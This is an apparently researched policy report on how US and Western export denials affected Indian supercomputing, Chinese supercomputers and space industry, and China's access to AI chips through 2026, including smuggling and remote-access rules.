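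*Fray over Cray*, as copied on the India Environment Portal, reports that C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs since 1991, four of them abroad. About seven years after the refusal, Cray, by then combined with Silicon Graphics, returned to the Indian market with much better machines. C-DAC lost several important engineers to Silicon Graphics. C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, suspected that the Americans wanted to stop India from developing a supercomputer industry. Another critic feared that Indian buyers would neglect their own development once they had Crays, and that Washington would then refuse them the next model.

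India kept making PARAMs. In November 2022 the fastest of them ranked 163rd in the world and ran on Nvidia chips. The institution that built them had lasted more than thirty years without making India self-reliant in chips, the most important component.

Supporters of the refusal saw PARAM as a success for the policy. In a press report reprinted by Cray History, Gary Milhollin, who ran a Washington group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, said the refusal was vindicated because India had to develop its own supercomputer. This makes sense if the aim was delay, though the X-MP/14 limits how much delay can be credited to the policy.

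### China: a chip already on its way

The twice-yearly TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations, a test called Linpack. China's Tianhe-2, which used Intel processors and ran at 34 petaflops (34 million billion operations a second), led the list from June 2013 to November 2015. In 2015 the US government blocked exports of Intel's high-end chips to several Chinese supercomputing centres that it believed had used American processors in nuclear weapons work.

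In June 2016, just over a year after the refusal, a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer at 93 petaflops, using processors designed and made in China. It looks like an impressive response to the refusal.

TaihuLight's 260-core processor came too early to have been a response to the refusal. The machine's designers had already built a computer called BlueLight, which started work in 2011 on an earlier chip from the same ShenWei family. *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes the new machine as BlueLight's successor, with money from the same long-running state research programme that had supported earlier Chinese supercomputers. The paper, submitted in May 2016, mentions that software work had begun on a pilot system about a year earlier. That was within a few months of the refusal, and designing and manufacturing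 a new processor takes much longer. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, also thought the embargo had probably not affected TaihuLight's timing, though he credited it with prompting a more concerted Chinese effort on such chips.

The effects of the refusal are clearer in Tianhe-2. Feldman reports that many people expected new Intel chips to take it to around 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight appeared. Instead, its operators replaced some of its Intel chips with a Chinese design, the Matrix-2000, and the upgraded machine entered the list in June 2018 at 61 petaflops. The refusal seems to have delayed the upgrade by at least two years and left the machine much slower than expected. It also led the operators to use a Chinese chip where they would otherwise have used Intel's.

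TaihuLight's processors were fast, but its memory was too slow to keep them supplied with data. It had about 1.3 petabytes of memory, slightly less than Japan's K computer, which was only about a ninth as fast. Fu and colleagues acknowledged that the limited memory bandwidth made it much harder to adapt a standard climate model. On HPCG, a benchmark that depends more on moving data, TaihuLight reached only 0.3% of its peak speed, while Japan's later Fugaku reached 2.8%, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). But Jack Dongarra, one of the TOP500's organisers, had concluded in 2016 that TaihuLight was not a stunt. Three programs that ran on it were finalists for that year's Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific work on supercomputers. TaihuLight led the TOP500 for four lists, until June 2018.

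### The missing machines

China was proud of TaihuLight and published its design in detail, but its successors were much less public. In June 2019 the Commerce Department put several more Chinese supercomputer companies on the Entity List, which it has also used against Huawei and Chinese chipmakers. In April 2021 it added the designers of the Sunway chips and the national supercomputing centres in Wuxi, where TaihuLight stood, and Shenzhen. After that, China's newest large machines stayed off the TOP500.

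Accounts differ on when China stopped submitting systems to the TOP500 list. Jon Peddie Research (2026) dates its last Linpack submission to 2019, while Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* puts the end of submissions around 2021. The Express Tribune (2026) described China's 2026 entry as its first in three years. The dates may differ because smaller commercial systems could have kept appearing after the biggest ones stopped. China's count fell as older machines became too slow to qualify. It had more than 200 systems on the list in 2019 and 18 in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

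Outsiders learned about the missing machines mainly from scientists who had used them. Researchers competing for the Gordon Bell Prize have to describe the computer they ran on, and their papers revealed two large systems, Tianhe-3 and a new Sunway machine often called OceanLight. The papers show what kind of chip China has but leave it unclear how many computers contain it. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on the world's supercomputers, thinks TaihuLight became the "New Sunway" in 2021. But that would have meant replacing every processor and installing 2.6 times as many nodes, so he accepts that the New Sunway may be a separate machine.

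The listings are a plausible cause of this silence, which followed them closely. According to Tom's Hardware, Dongarra heard from China that researchers were not permitted to submit results. China also has an obvious motive to withhold them, since Washington could use a detailed entry to identify which suppliers to cut off next, and a record-breaking entry might provoke it to do so.

But China had not gone silent after the refusal of 2015, and it announced TaihuLight the following year. The difference may be that the earlier measure hit centres that used Intel's chips, while the later ones hit the designers of Chinese chips, who had more to hide. Beijing was also restricting foreigners' access to company records and academic databases in the early 2020s, so the silence about supercomputers may have been part of a wider turn towards secrecy.

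Some owners of large computers do not care about the list. The Express Tribune points out that most American cloud companies do not submit their systems, although nobody is denying them chips. It cites research that found xAI's Colossus was probably already more powerful than El Capitan, the American government machine that then led the list.

In June 2026, China returned to first place in the TOP500 with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that it reached 2.198 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), more than 20% ahead of El Capitan. It uses Chinese processors and no separate accelerator chips, and it draws 42 megawatts, compared with El Capitan's 30. Dongarra went to Shenzhen to inspect it, according to World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*. Work on the hardware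 began in 2023, two years after Washington listed the centre that houses it.

This makes it hard to argue that denial produces lasting secrecy. China seems to publish when it expects to gain from it. The Express Tribune's report suggests that China wanted recognition for its chip design, and People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) used the result to promote that recognition. A country may also have less reason to hide its machines once it can make them without foreign technology, though nobody outside China knows whether it has reached that point.

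The new openness is limited. The November 2026 list from TOP500 (2026) contained no other big new system from China. LineShine's owners disclosed its speed, memory and network but, according to Dongarra's report, not who made the processor or by what process. ITPro cites an analysis that attributes the processor to Huawei. TaihuLight's builders also did not disclose their chip's process node in 2016. China has been most consistently secretive about manufacturing, which export controls target and an inspector would most need to know about.

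Even a complete TOP500 would be a poor measure of a country's capacity for AI. LineShine's theoretical peak at the lower precision common in AI training is about 11 exaflops, roughly that of 11,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell about 2,000 times that much computing power in 2026.

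## Did US satellite restrictions after 1999 help China's space industry?

The restrictions probably helped China's space industry a little, by pushing Chinese buyers away from American satellites and towards European and Chinese ones. But most of China's rise in space came from state money, planning and military demand that had little to do with American rules. The restrictions also cost American companies some sales, though they did less lasting damage than the US industry claimed at the time.

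### From Chinese rockets to the munitions list

In 1976 the United States began regulating commercial satellites as weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's export rules for items on the US Munitions List. In 1988 the government nevertheless allowed Chinese rockets to launch American satellites. According to Matthew Daniels's *The History and Future of US–China Competition and Cooperation in Space* (2020), no non-Western government had handled one before. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress banned these launches unless the president declared each one in the national interest. Presidents repeatedly did so, and armed guards stayed with the satellites until lift-off.

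China's Long March rockets exploded in 1992 and 1995 while carrying satellites built by the American company Hughes. *Satellite Launches in the PRC* (1999), by a select committee of the US House of Representatives, describes the worst known failure at length. On 15 February 1996, a Long March 3B on its first commercial flight crashed just after lift-off with Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral.

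The insurers would not cover further launches until they knew what had gone wrong, so the Chinese launch company set up a review committee that included engineers from Loral and Hughes. The committee had no US government officials (Hoffner 2020, *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*). Loral and Hughes had permission to discuss their satellites but not the rocket, and a rocket that can reach orbit has much in common with a long-range missile.

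The Select Committee's report, known as the Cox Report after chairman Christopher Cox, cited an interagency team that had studied the damage. The team thought the review might have helped China find the fault sooner. It worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose failures, which could make all of China's rockets and missiles more reliable.

China had 28 successful launches in a row after 1996, according to *China*, a chronology written for Congress (Kan 2003). The American advice may have helped. But China was also reforming its own testing and quality control, and *PRC Space and Missile Capabilities* (Pollpeter 2023) dates the start of its management reforms to the 1990s.

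Many in Congress blamed looser export rules. The government had moved commercial satellites from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's in stages that ended in 1996. In 1998, before the Cox Report came out, Congress voted to move them back. The change took effect on 15 March 1999 and removed the president's power to reverse it. Satellites and their parts became the only goods with civilian uses that American law required the government to treat as weapons. Separate sanctions barred satellite exports to China from September 2001. Kan reported in 2003 that China had launched no commercial satellites since 2000.

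Congress was worried about China, but the new rules applied to everyone. Under the Commerce Department's earlier rules, a European company could usually resell a satellite without US approval if controlled American parts made up less than 25% of its value. ITAR required another licence if the satellite contained even one American part. Daniels describes an American company that sent security officers to Russia to guard a metal satellite stand that looked just like a coffee table.

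*Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), by the Departments of Defense and State, made the official case for loosening the rules. In 2011 the Pentagon reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% of them without conditions and turned down or returned only 0.3%. The departments concluded that ordinary communications satellites and the less capable imaging satellites no longer needed to be on the munitions list.

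Congress agreed, and the change took effect in November 2014, but Congress insisted on keeping the ban on China. The departments had proposed that a European company could not send a satellite to China if it contained even one American connector designed for satellites, unless Washington granted a licence, which it would normally refuse. Buyers who wanted to use Chinese rockets therefore still wanted satellites with no American parts after 2014.

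### What American companies lost

The usual evidence of lost sales comes from two government surveys. The first, published in 2007, drew on replies from 202 space companies, which blamed ITAR licensing for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or about $588 million a year. Hoffner puts this at about 1% of American space revenue but 17% of the industry's foreign sales. The same survey found that American firms' share of world satellite-manufacturing revenue had fallen from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005.

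The second survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), was much larger, with replies from 3,780 organisations. Of these, 995 had exported space products or services under the controls. About a third of these exporters reported lost sales, totalling between $988 million and $2 billion from 2009 to 2012. Two organisations each reported losses above $100 million, so together they account for at least a fifth of the lower total.

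Companies estimated these losses themselves, and they had an interest in looser rules. Some of the losses also came from confusion about the regulations. One company could not make sense of them and refused to sell magnets to a Canadian manufacturer, even though the manufacturer had told it that the parts were not controlled. Clearer rules might have saved that sale without changing what Washington was trying to protect.

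Individual customers' decisions are better evidence. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to American export rules after 1999. They ordered more than six from European and Israeli companies instead, which cost the United States perhaps $1.5 billion to $3 billion. In 2003 Arabsat, an Arab satellite operator, chose the European company Astrium over Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier, mainly because it feared licensing would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also chose Astrium.

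In 2002, the French company Alcatel Space began to market "ITAR-free" satellites, which were supposed to contain no American parts that would bring them under the rules. A Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005. Alcatel's share of the world market rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004. In the 2014 survey, 223 organisations said that American rules had encouraged foreign competitors to offer ITAR-free products. Robert Gates, the US defense secretary, cited such satellites when he argued for reform.

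Hoffner thinks this story is mostly wrong. By 2009 the American share of satellite manufacturing had almost returned to its old level, and in 2013 it reached a record 69%, even though ITAR still applied. The 2014 survey report repeated the older figures, which ended in 2005. The figures from before 1999 are misleading too. Companies build satellites years before launch, so many of the satellites behind American firms' 63% share in 1996–1998 were ordered in the early 1990s, when satellites were also under ITAR.

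He blames much of the fall on the telecommunications crash. The American operator Iridium went bankrupt in 1999 and Globalstar in 2002, and Teledesic cancelled its plans for a large constellation. Iridium had put up 88 satellites between 1997 and 1999, which probably made the American share look unusually high just before the rules changed. The Space Review also mentions the crash but notes that American manufacturers suffered more than others. That may be because of ITAR, or because they had depended more on the customers that failed.

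Hoffner also points out that the American share had already fallen by 2005, when the first ITAR-free satellite appeared in industry figures, which count a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch. ITAR-free satellites can therefore explain little of the fall, but ITAR itself may still have contributed. If a satellite takes about three years from order to launch, customers ordered most of those launched in 2002–2005 after the rules had changed, and some of those customers were avoiding American suppliers.

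Some satellites sold as ITAR-free also contained American parts. The State Department found that the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable of them, had never been ITAR-free, because American suppliers such as Aeroflex had sold components for it without the necessary licences. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had dropped its ITAR-free satellites. Europe depended more on American technology than its salesmen said, and American components had presumably gone to Chinese launch sites despite the ban.

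Daniels accepts that the market-share figures are hard to interpret but still thinks the rules raised American companies' costs and gave European companies more business. This seems right and is compatible with most of what Hoffner says. American companies lost some contracts, especially in China, and spent a lot of time on paperwork, but they kept their lead in making satellites. Hoffner's figures cannot show how much higher the American share would have been under looser rules.

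### What China built

China launched only a handful of satellites before 2000. Its space budget was small for decades, and the Cultural Revolution had destroyed a generation of scientific talent. In 2003 it put its first astronaut in orbit. By December 2024, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Final Frontier*, it had more than 1,060 satellites in orbit, up from fewer than 200 at the end of 2015. About 510 of them could gather intelligence for the armed forces, for example by detecting American ships and aircraft.

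China's satellite navigation system, BeiDou, began with a test satellite in 2000 and achieved global coverage in 2020. *How Innovative Is China's Space Industry?*, published in June 2026 by the American think tank ITIF, counts 50 active BeiDou satellites, compared with 37 for America's GPS. It rates BeiDou as more innovative, partly because BeiDou satellites can communicate with one another instead of relying entirely on ground stations. It also judges that China has overtaken the United States in several kinds of satellite imaging. China's space station, Tiangong, began operating in 2022.

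In 2014 China opened rocket launching and satellite imaging to private investment. By June 2026 it had more than 500 private space companies, though state-owned groups still dominated the industry. The consultant Curcio told the commission in *China's Commercial Space Industry and Supply Chains* (2025) that the commercial sector was extremely vibrant but in some ways tenuous.

China's rockets have held its space industry back. As of June 2026 China had no reusable rocket in operation, while the American company SpaceX had flown them for years at a fraction of the cost of single-use rockets. China carried out 28% of the world's launches in 2025 but put up only 8% of the world's satellites. It plans two satellite internet networks, Guowang and Qianfan, with a combined total of about 28,000 satellites by 2030. ITIF thinks it will probably miss that target, and CSIS's *A Match Made Under Heaven*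 finds a large gap between China's plans for such networks and its launches so far.

China therefore competes well with the United States in some areas of space technology and trails badly in others. Its technology is good enough for military purposes, since guiding missiles or watching an aircraft carrier does not require cheap reusable rockets. Such rockets would be very useful for launching thousands of internet satellites.

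### How much of this came from the ban

The ban may not explain why China's space industry progressed slowly in the decade when American satellites flew on Chinese rockets and quickly afterwards. China's space budget was already growing steadily in the 1990s, and Daniels thinks that this laid the foundation for the later boom. With more money, China would probably have launched more satellites under either set of American rules.

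Pollpeter gives several causes for China's success. The government planned its space projects 10 to 15 years ahead and funded them generously. It put one person in charge of each programme and hired younger engineers who knew modern manufacturing methods. Russia and Ukraine, which had inherited the Soviet space industry, supplied know-how that the United States would not. By the Chinese space agency's count, China and Russia collaborated on more than 100 projects between 2001 and 2016. China had also made self-reliance a principle of its space and missile programme in 1956, long before the ban, although it relied heavily on Soviet help at first.

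The ban explains even less about China's commercial space companies. Most were founded after the government let private investors into the industry in 2014, fifteen years after the US rules changed. MERICS (2026), a German research institute on China, traces the push for satellite internet to SpaceX's Starlink network and its use in the war in Ukraine. Beijing admired and feared Starlink, and would presumably have responded to it even if American companies had been free to sell satellites to China.

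The best evidence that the ban encouraged domestic production is the DFH-4, a standard design for large communications satellites from the China Academy of Space Technology. According to The Space Review, China committed to the design after American satellites became unavailable. It soon found foreign buyers too. At home, Chinese manufacturers no longer had to compete with American ones for orders. But Chinese operators could still buy European and Israeli satellites, so the ban did not force China to depend on its own.

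The US controls led China to change suppliers as well as to build more for itself, which complicates the idea that denial leads directly to self-reliance. European governments continued to treat commercial satellites as civilian goods with possible military uses. In Daniels's view, the controls almost certainly slowed the flow of American technology to China, but they also made Europe's space industry more independent and brought it closer to China's. China appears to have used European technology to speed up its work on BeiDou.

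The restrictions also hurt China's commercial launch business. They barred foreign satellites with American parts from launching on Chinese rockets, so China lost much of its export market. The space journalist de Selding, in *Globalizing small-satellite supply chain makes US ITAR regulations less relevant*, writes that the rules stunted China's launch exports but failed completely to slow its rocket development, because demand at home was strong enough. A smaller country could not have made up for lost foreign customers so easily.

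The restrictions as a whole probably did not fail completely. Pollpeter thinks that they slowed China without stopping it, and may have been effective in the short to medium term. Nobody seems to have measured the delay. Qian (2024) reports in *China's Space Economy* that American sanctions imposed since 2018 have restricted Chinese progress but also led Beijing to mobilise more of the country's resources for space technology.

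The Defense and State Departments argued in 2012 that when foreign companies avoid American parts, the United States not only loses sales but also learns less about what other countries are building. The earlier launches had given Washington a view inside China. American guards had been at the launch sites, and the 1998 law required government monitors at technical meetings, but this was of little use once the launches stopped. Congress cut off another source of information in 2011, when it barred NASA from working directly with China in most cases.

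It is less clear how much Washington would have learned from continued contact. Two heads of NASA had already found their Chinese counterparts frustratingly secretive, and Daniels doubts that China would share much even if the United States offered to cooperate. Washington probably lost mainly knowledge of which parts China was buying and who was using them.

Hwang and Weinstein, writing for CSET, Georgetown University's research centre on technology and security, studied satellites to see what denial could achieve in newer fields such as AI. They conclude that export controls can delay a determined rival but are unlikely to stop it, and that controls become much less effective as an advanced technology becomes common. This happened with small satellites around 2000, when better microelectronics and sensors made them commercially useful and brought advanced capabilities within reach of more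 countries, including China.

CSET also found that denial works better when production is concentrated in a few places. The United States benefited from such concentration for a time, but it could not control the supply of satellites alone once Europe and Israel were selling similar ones. In 2012, the Defense and State Departments similarly said that strict American controls on goods that others sold freely would not stop an adversary from developing its own space systems.

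China found some components harder to replace. Radiation in orbit damages ordinary electronics, so satellites need chips hardened against it. Pollpeter found that these chips appeared often in American cases about illegal space exports to China, which suggests that Chinese manufacturers still had trouble making good ones. He thinks this may be one reason Chinese spacecraft have not lasted as long as American ones.

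## How have US controls on chips for China worked since 2018?

US controls have kept Nvidia's best chips and the most advanced chip-making machines out of ordinary trade with China, but Chinese companies still get much of their computing power from American technology. An analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 55% in 2025. Washington has mostly closed one supply route at a time, and buyers have switched to another. Since 2025 it has also reversed several of its decisions, while Beijing has begun to reject American chips.

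### One company at a time

The first big case was the punishment of ZTE, a Chinese company that admitted in 2017 to illegally selling American equipment to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and barred American firms from supplying it for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips, so it shut down most of its business within weeks. President Trump then settled for a $1 billion fine and new management, and the ban ended in July. ZTE went back to buying American chips, but the Chinese government had seen how quickly the US government could stop a large Chinese company.

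In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which meant American suppliers needed licences to sell to it. But Huawei designed many of its own chips and had TSMC make them in Taiwan, and those chips contained too little American material to fall under the rules.

The department dealt with this by rewriting the foreign direct product rule in May 2020. Foreign factories that used American tools, such as TSMC's, now needed a licence to make chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so in August the department extended the rule to almost any chip made with American technology if Huawei was involved in the sale. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September. Huawei had briefly been the world's largest phone maker that year, but by 2021 it had dropped out of the top five, which is more visible damage than any later step has done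 to its target.

Huawei then needed a Chinese manufacturer, and the obvious one was SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The US added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, but the listing was strict only for equipment uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Most chip-making tools work for several generations of chips, so SMIC could keep buying tools for older chips and use them for newer ones. Other Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best AI chips.

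### From companies to a country

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to control advanced AI chips for the whole of China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000.

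The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia had to change only one. For China it made the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of its best chips but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second. This made them somewhat worse for training very large models but little worse for other uses.

The October 2022 rules also required licences to send American tools to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping those factories without permission. A factory that said it made only older chips could still buy many of the same tools, and Japanese and Dutch toolmakers could keep selling.

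A year later the department removed the data-transfer condition, so the controls now covered the A800 and H800. It added a measure of performance per square millimetre to stop companies from selling smaller chips in larger numbers instead. According to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, the department presented these changes as closing loopholes in the 2022 rules. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China.

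Nvidia responded with the H20. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, which put it just below the new limits, but its memory is faster. The rules did not cover memory. A chip running a language model has to read much of the model from memory to produce each word, and it often spends more time reading than calculating. The H20 was therefore quite good for running models but poor for training them.

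In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including HBM made in South Korea, and brought more foreign-made tools under American rules. The rule mainly hurt Chinese companies that make their own AI chips and need foreign memory for them. These companies had been stockpiling HBM while the rule was in preparation. HBM already packaged inside a permitted chip, such as the H20, was still legal.

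The next gap was at TSMC, which had made chips for a Chinese designer without knowing that they would end up in Huawei's AI processors. Until then, a factory could largely take its customer's word. In January 2025 the department issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required factories to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless they trusted its designer or an approved packager could confirm that it had too few transistors to be one.

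### What the allies do

The United States acts first and then presses the few governments whose companies make things China cannot easily replace. No international body can block sales to China the way any member of CoCom could block a sale of embargoed goods. The Netherlands stopped ASML from sending EUV machines to China in 2019 after American lobbying. Japan restricted 23 types of chip-making equipment from July 2023, and the Netherlands restricted ASML's better DUV machines from September of that year.

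As a result, American toolmakers faced controls for almost a year before their competitors did. Chinese factories used the time to stock up on tools, and they could still buy plenty under the limits that followed. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

The foreign direct product rule has partly replaced CoCom's vote as a way to get allies to apply similar controls. In December 2024 the United States claimed authority over many foreign-made chipmaking tools but exempted those from Japan, the Netherlands and several other countries with their own controls. An ally could keep control of its export licensing as long as its decisions roughly matched what Washington wanted. This is faster than CoCom's process, which required unanimous agreement among more than a dozen governments.

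It also commits the United States to less, so Washington did not need any ally's consent when it decided in 2025 to allow sales of better AI chips to China.

### Reversals

By late 2024 the main weakness in the controls was that a company could buy chips in other countries, such as those in Southeast Asia, and either smuggle them into China or rent them to Chinese customers. The outgoing Biden administration tried to address both practices in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued that January. It let close allies buy chips fairly freely, limited how many most other countries could import, and continued to shut out China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also controlled the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

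The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that industry and several allied governments had objected to it. The administration promised a replacement but did not produce one for eighteen months. Throughout that time, countries such as Malaysia and Singapore faced neither import limits nor a general licence requirement.

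Policy on direct sales to China changed even more often. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from these sales. After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same arithmetic speed, which is about six times the H20's.

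*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. The Commerce Department had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips, but would now consider each application on its merits. According to the Federal Register, exporters had to certify that American buyers had enough supply, that production for China would not take factory capacity from those buyers, and that the Chinese recipient had adequate security. The law firm Pillsbury adds that shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.

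An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China, and the government charged a 25% tariff on their entry. A control meant to deny China computing power now raised revenue for the US government. It is hard to see how China could treat such a control as a fixed rule, or as a penalty that good behaviour would lift.

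### Smuggling

Smuggling can get Chinese buyers the chips they want instead of the weaker ones that US thresholds allow. A server with eight H100s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and fits on a pallet. Usually a company outside China buys it legally and someone then sends it to China, much as Western European firms diverted American goods to the Soviet Union. Public estimates of how many chips reach China this way differ by more than a factor of ten.

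Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Nvidia had earlier said it had no evidence of diversion.

The senators were mainly interested in Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang said that, as far as he knew, it had not done so. But Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Huang told the senators that Nvidia's inspectors had the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes.

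*'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators asked for Nvidia's sales records on Megaspeed a month before Nvidia stopped selling to it. But Nvidia says Megaspeed was not on the Entity List at the time, and that the government had not sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. If so, the government let Nvidia, which profited from the sales, decide whether to continue them. House Republicans said after interviewing Huang that he could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed.

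Nvidia now has software, Fleet Intelligence, to help it locate its chips. CoCom never had anything like this. Reliable location checks would make smuggling much harder, though they would cover only Nvidia's chips.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's best chips without breaking American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that data centres could therefore serve customers in countries to which nobody could ship the chips. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy H100s after 2023, but could rent them from a Malaysian company without one.

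Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Kok and colleagues also cite a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made before the latest rule, that this overseas supply would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Combining Wang's 30% share with the 1 million figure would give Chinese companies over 3 million H100-equivalents in total, though the analysts may not have counted in the same way.

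Washington had more control over chips that Chinese developers rented than over chips smuggled into China. Rented chips stayed outside China, where an operator could switch them off and investigators could find out who was using them. Some members of Congress were more concerned that Chinese developers were training models on them. The House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*), but the administration acted before the bill became law.

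### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule is interim, so BIS can still revise it after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

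The main provision requires anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The same rule applies to computing power for companies from Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

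Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a significant volume at a total performance score above 12 million, which is about 750 H100s with a score of 16,000 each. Running continuously, those chips would take about 13 months to reach the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk. The leading models now require far more computing than that, so a company that stayed under the limit could not train one in any useful time.

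The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones that work as one. It limits training more than running finished models, because chips used for training have to exchange data constantly and separate sites are of little use. To run finished models, a company could presumably rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites and divide its users among them.

The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold after receiving its chips, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. If they do not, they "face future export restrictions". The main threat is that they will be unable to buy more American chips. That will worry a company with plans to expand more than it will worry one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison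 Foerster calls some of the government's assertions about the legality of past rentals contestable, which is unsurprising given what BIS had said in 2009 and 2014.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a user sees, are exempt because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. But they run on the same kinds of chips as other AI, so an operator will have to know what its customer is doing as well as who owns it.

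A second provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls. The rule gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip. It also formally repeals the diffusion framework, the worldwide system of limits that Washington had already dropped, but the new licence requirement restores part of that system for the five countries.

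### First effects

Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, reported their earnings that week. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) says Tencent's executives expected no effect on the cloud business, which mostly runs existing models and can do so on Chinese chips. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he said.

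Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that growth in cloud revenue could slow from 53% in the latest quarter to between 30% and 45%, before recovering to 50% or more by 2028. Wu said that Alibaba's own chips could already train very large models, but he did not expect production to increase substantially until 2027 or 2028. The company also warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

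Both companies were making forecasts to investors and had reason to sound confident about Chinese chips, so their admissions about training are more credible than their reassurances. Business outside China was also disrupted. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner. At least two companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. An analyst at Maybank thought start-ups such as Moonshot AI would suffer most, since they might have to rent computing power from their larger rivals.

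By early December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to four people cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026) adds that Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget. How much the three companies can buy depends on how many chips Huawei and other Chinese companies can make.

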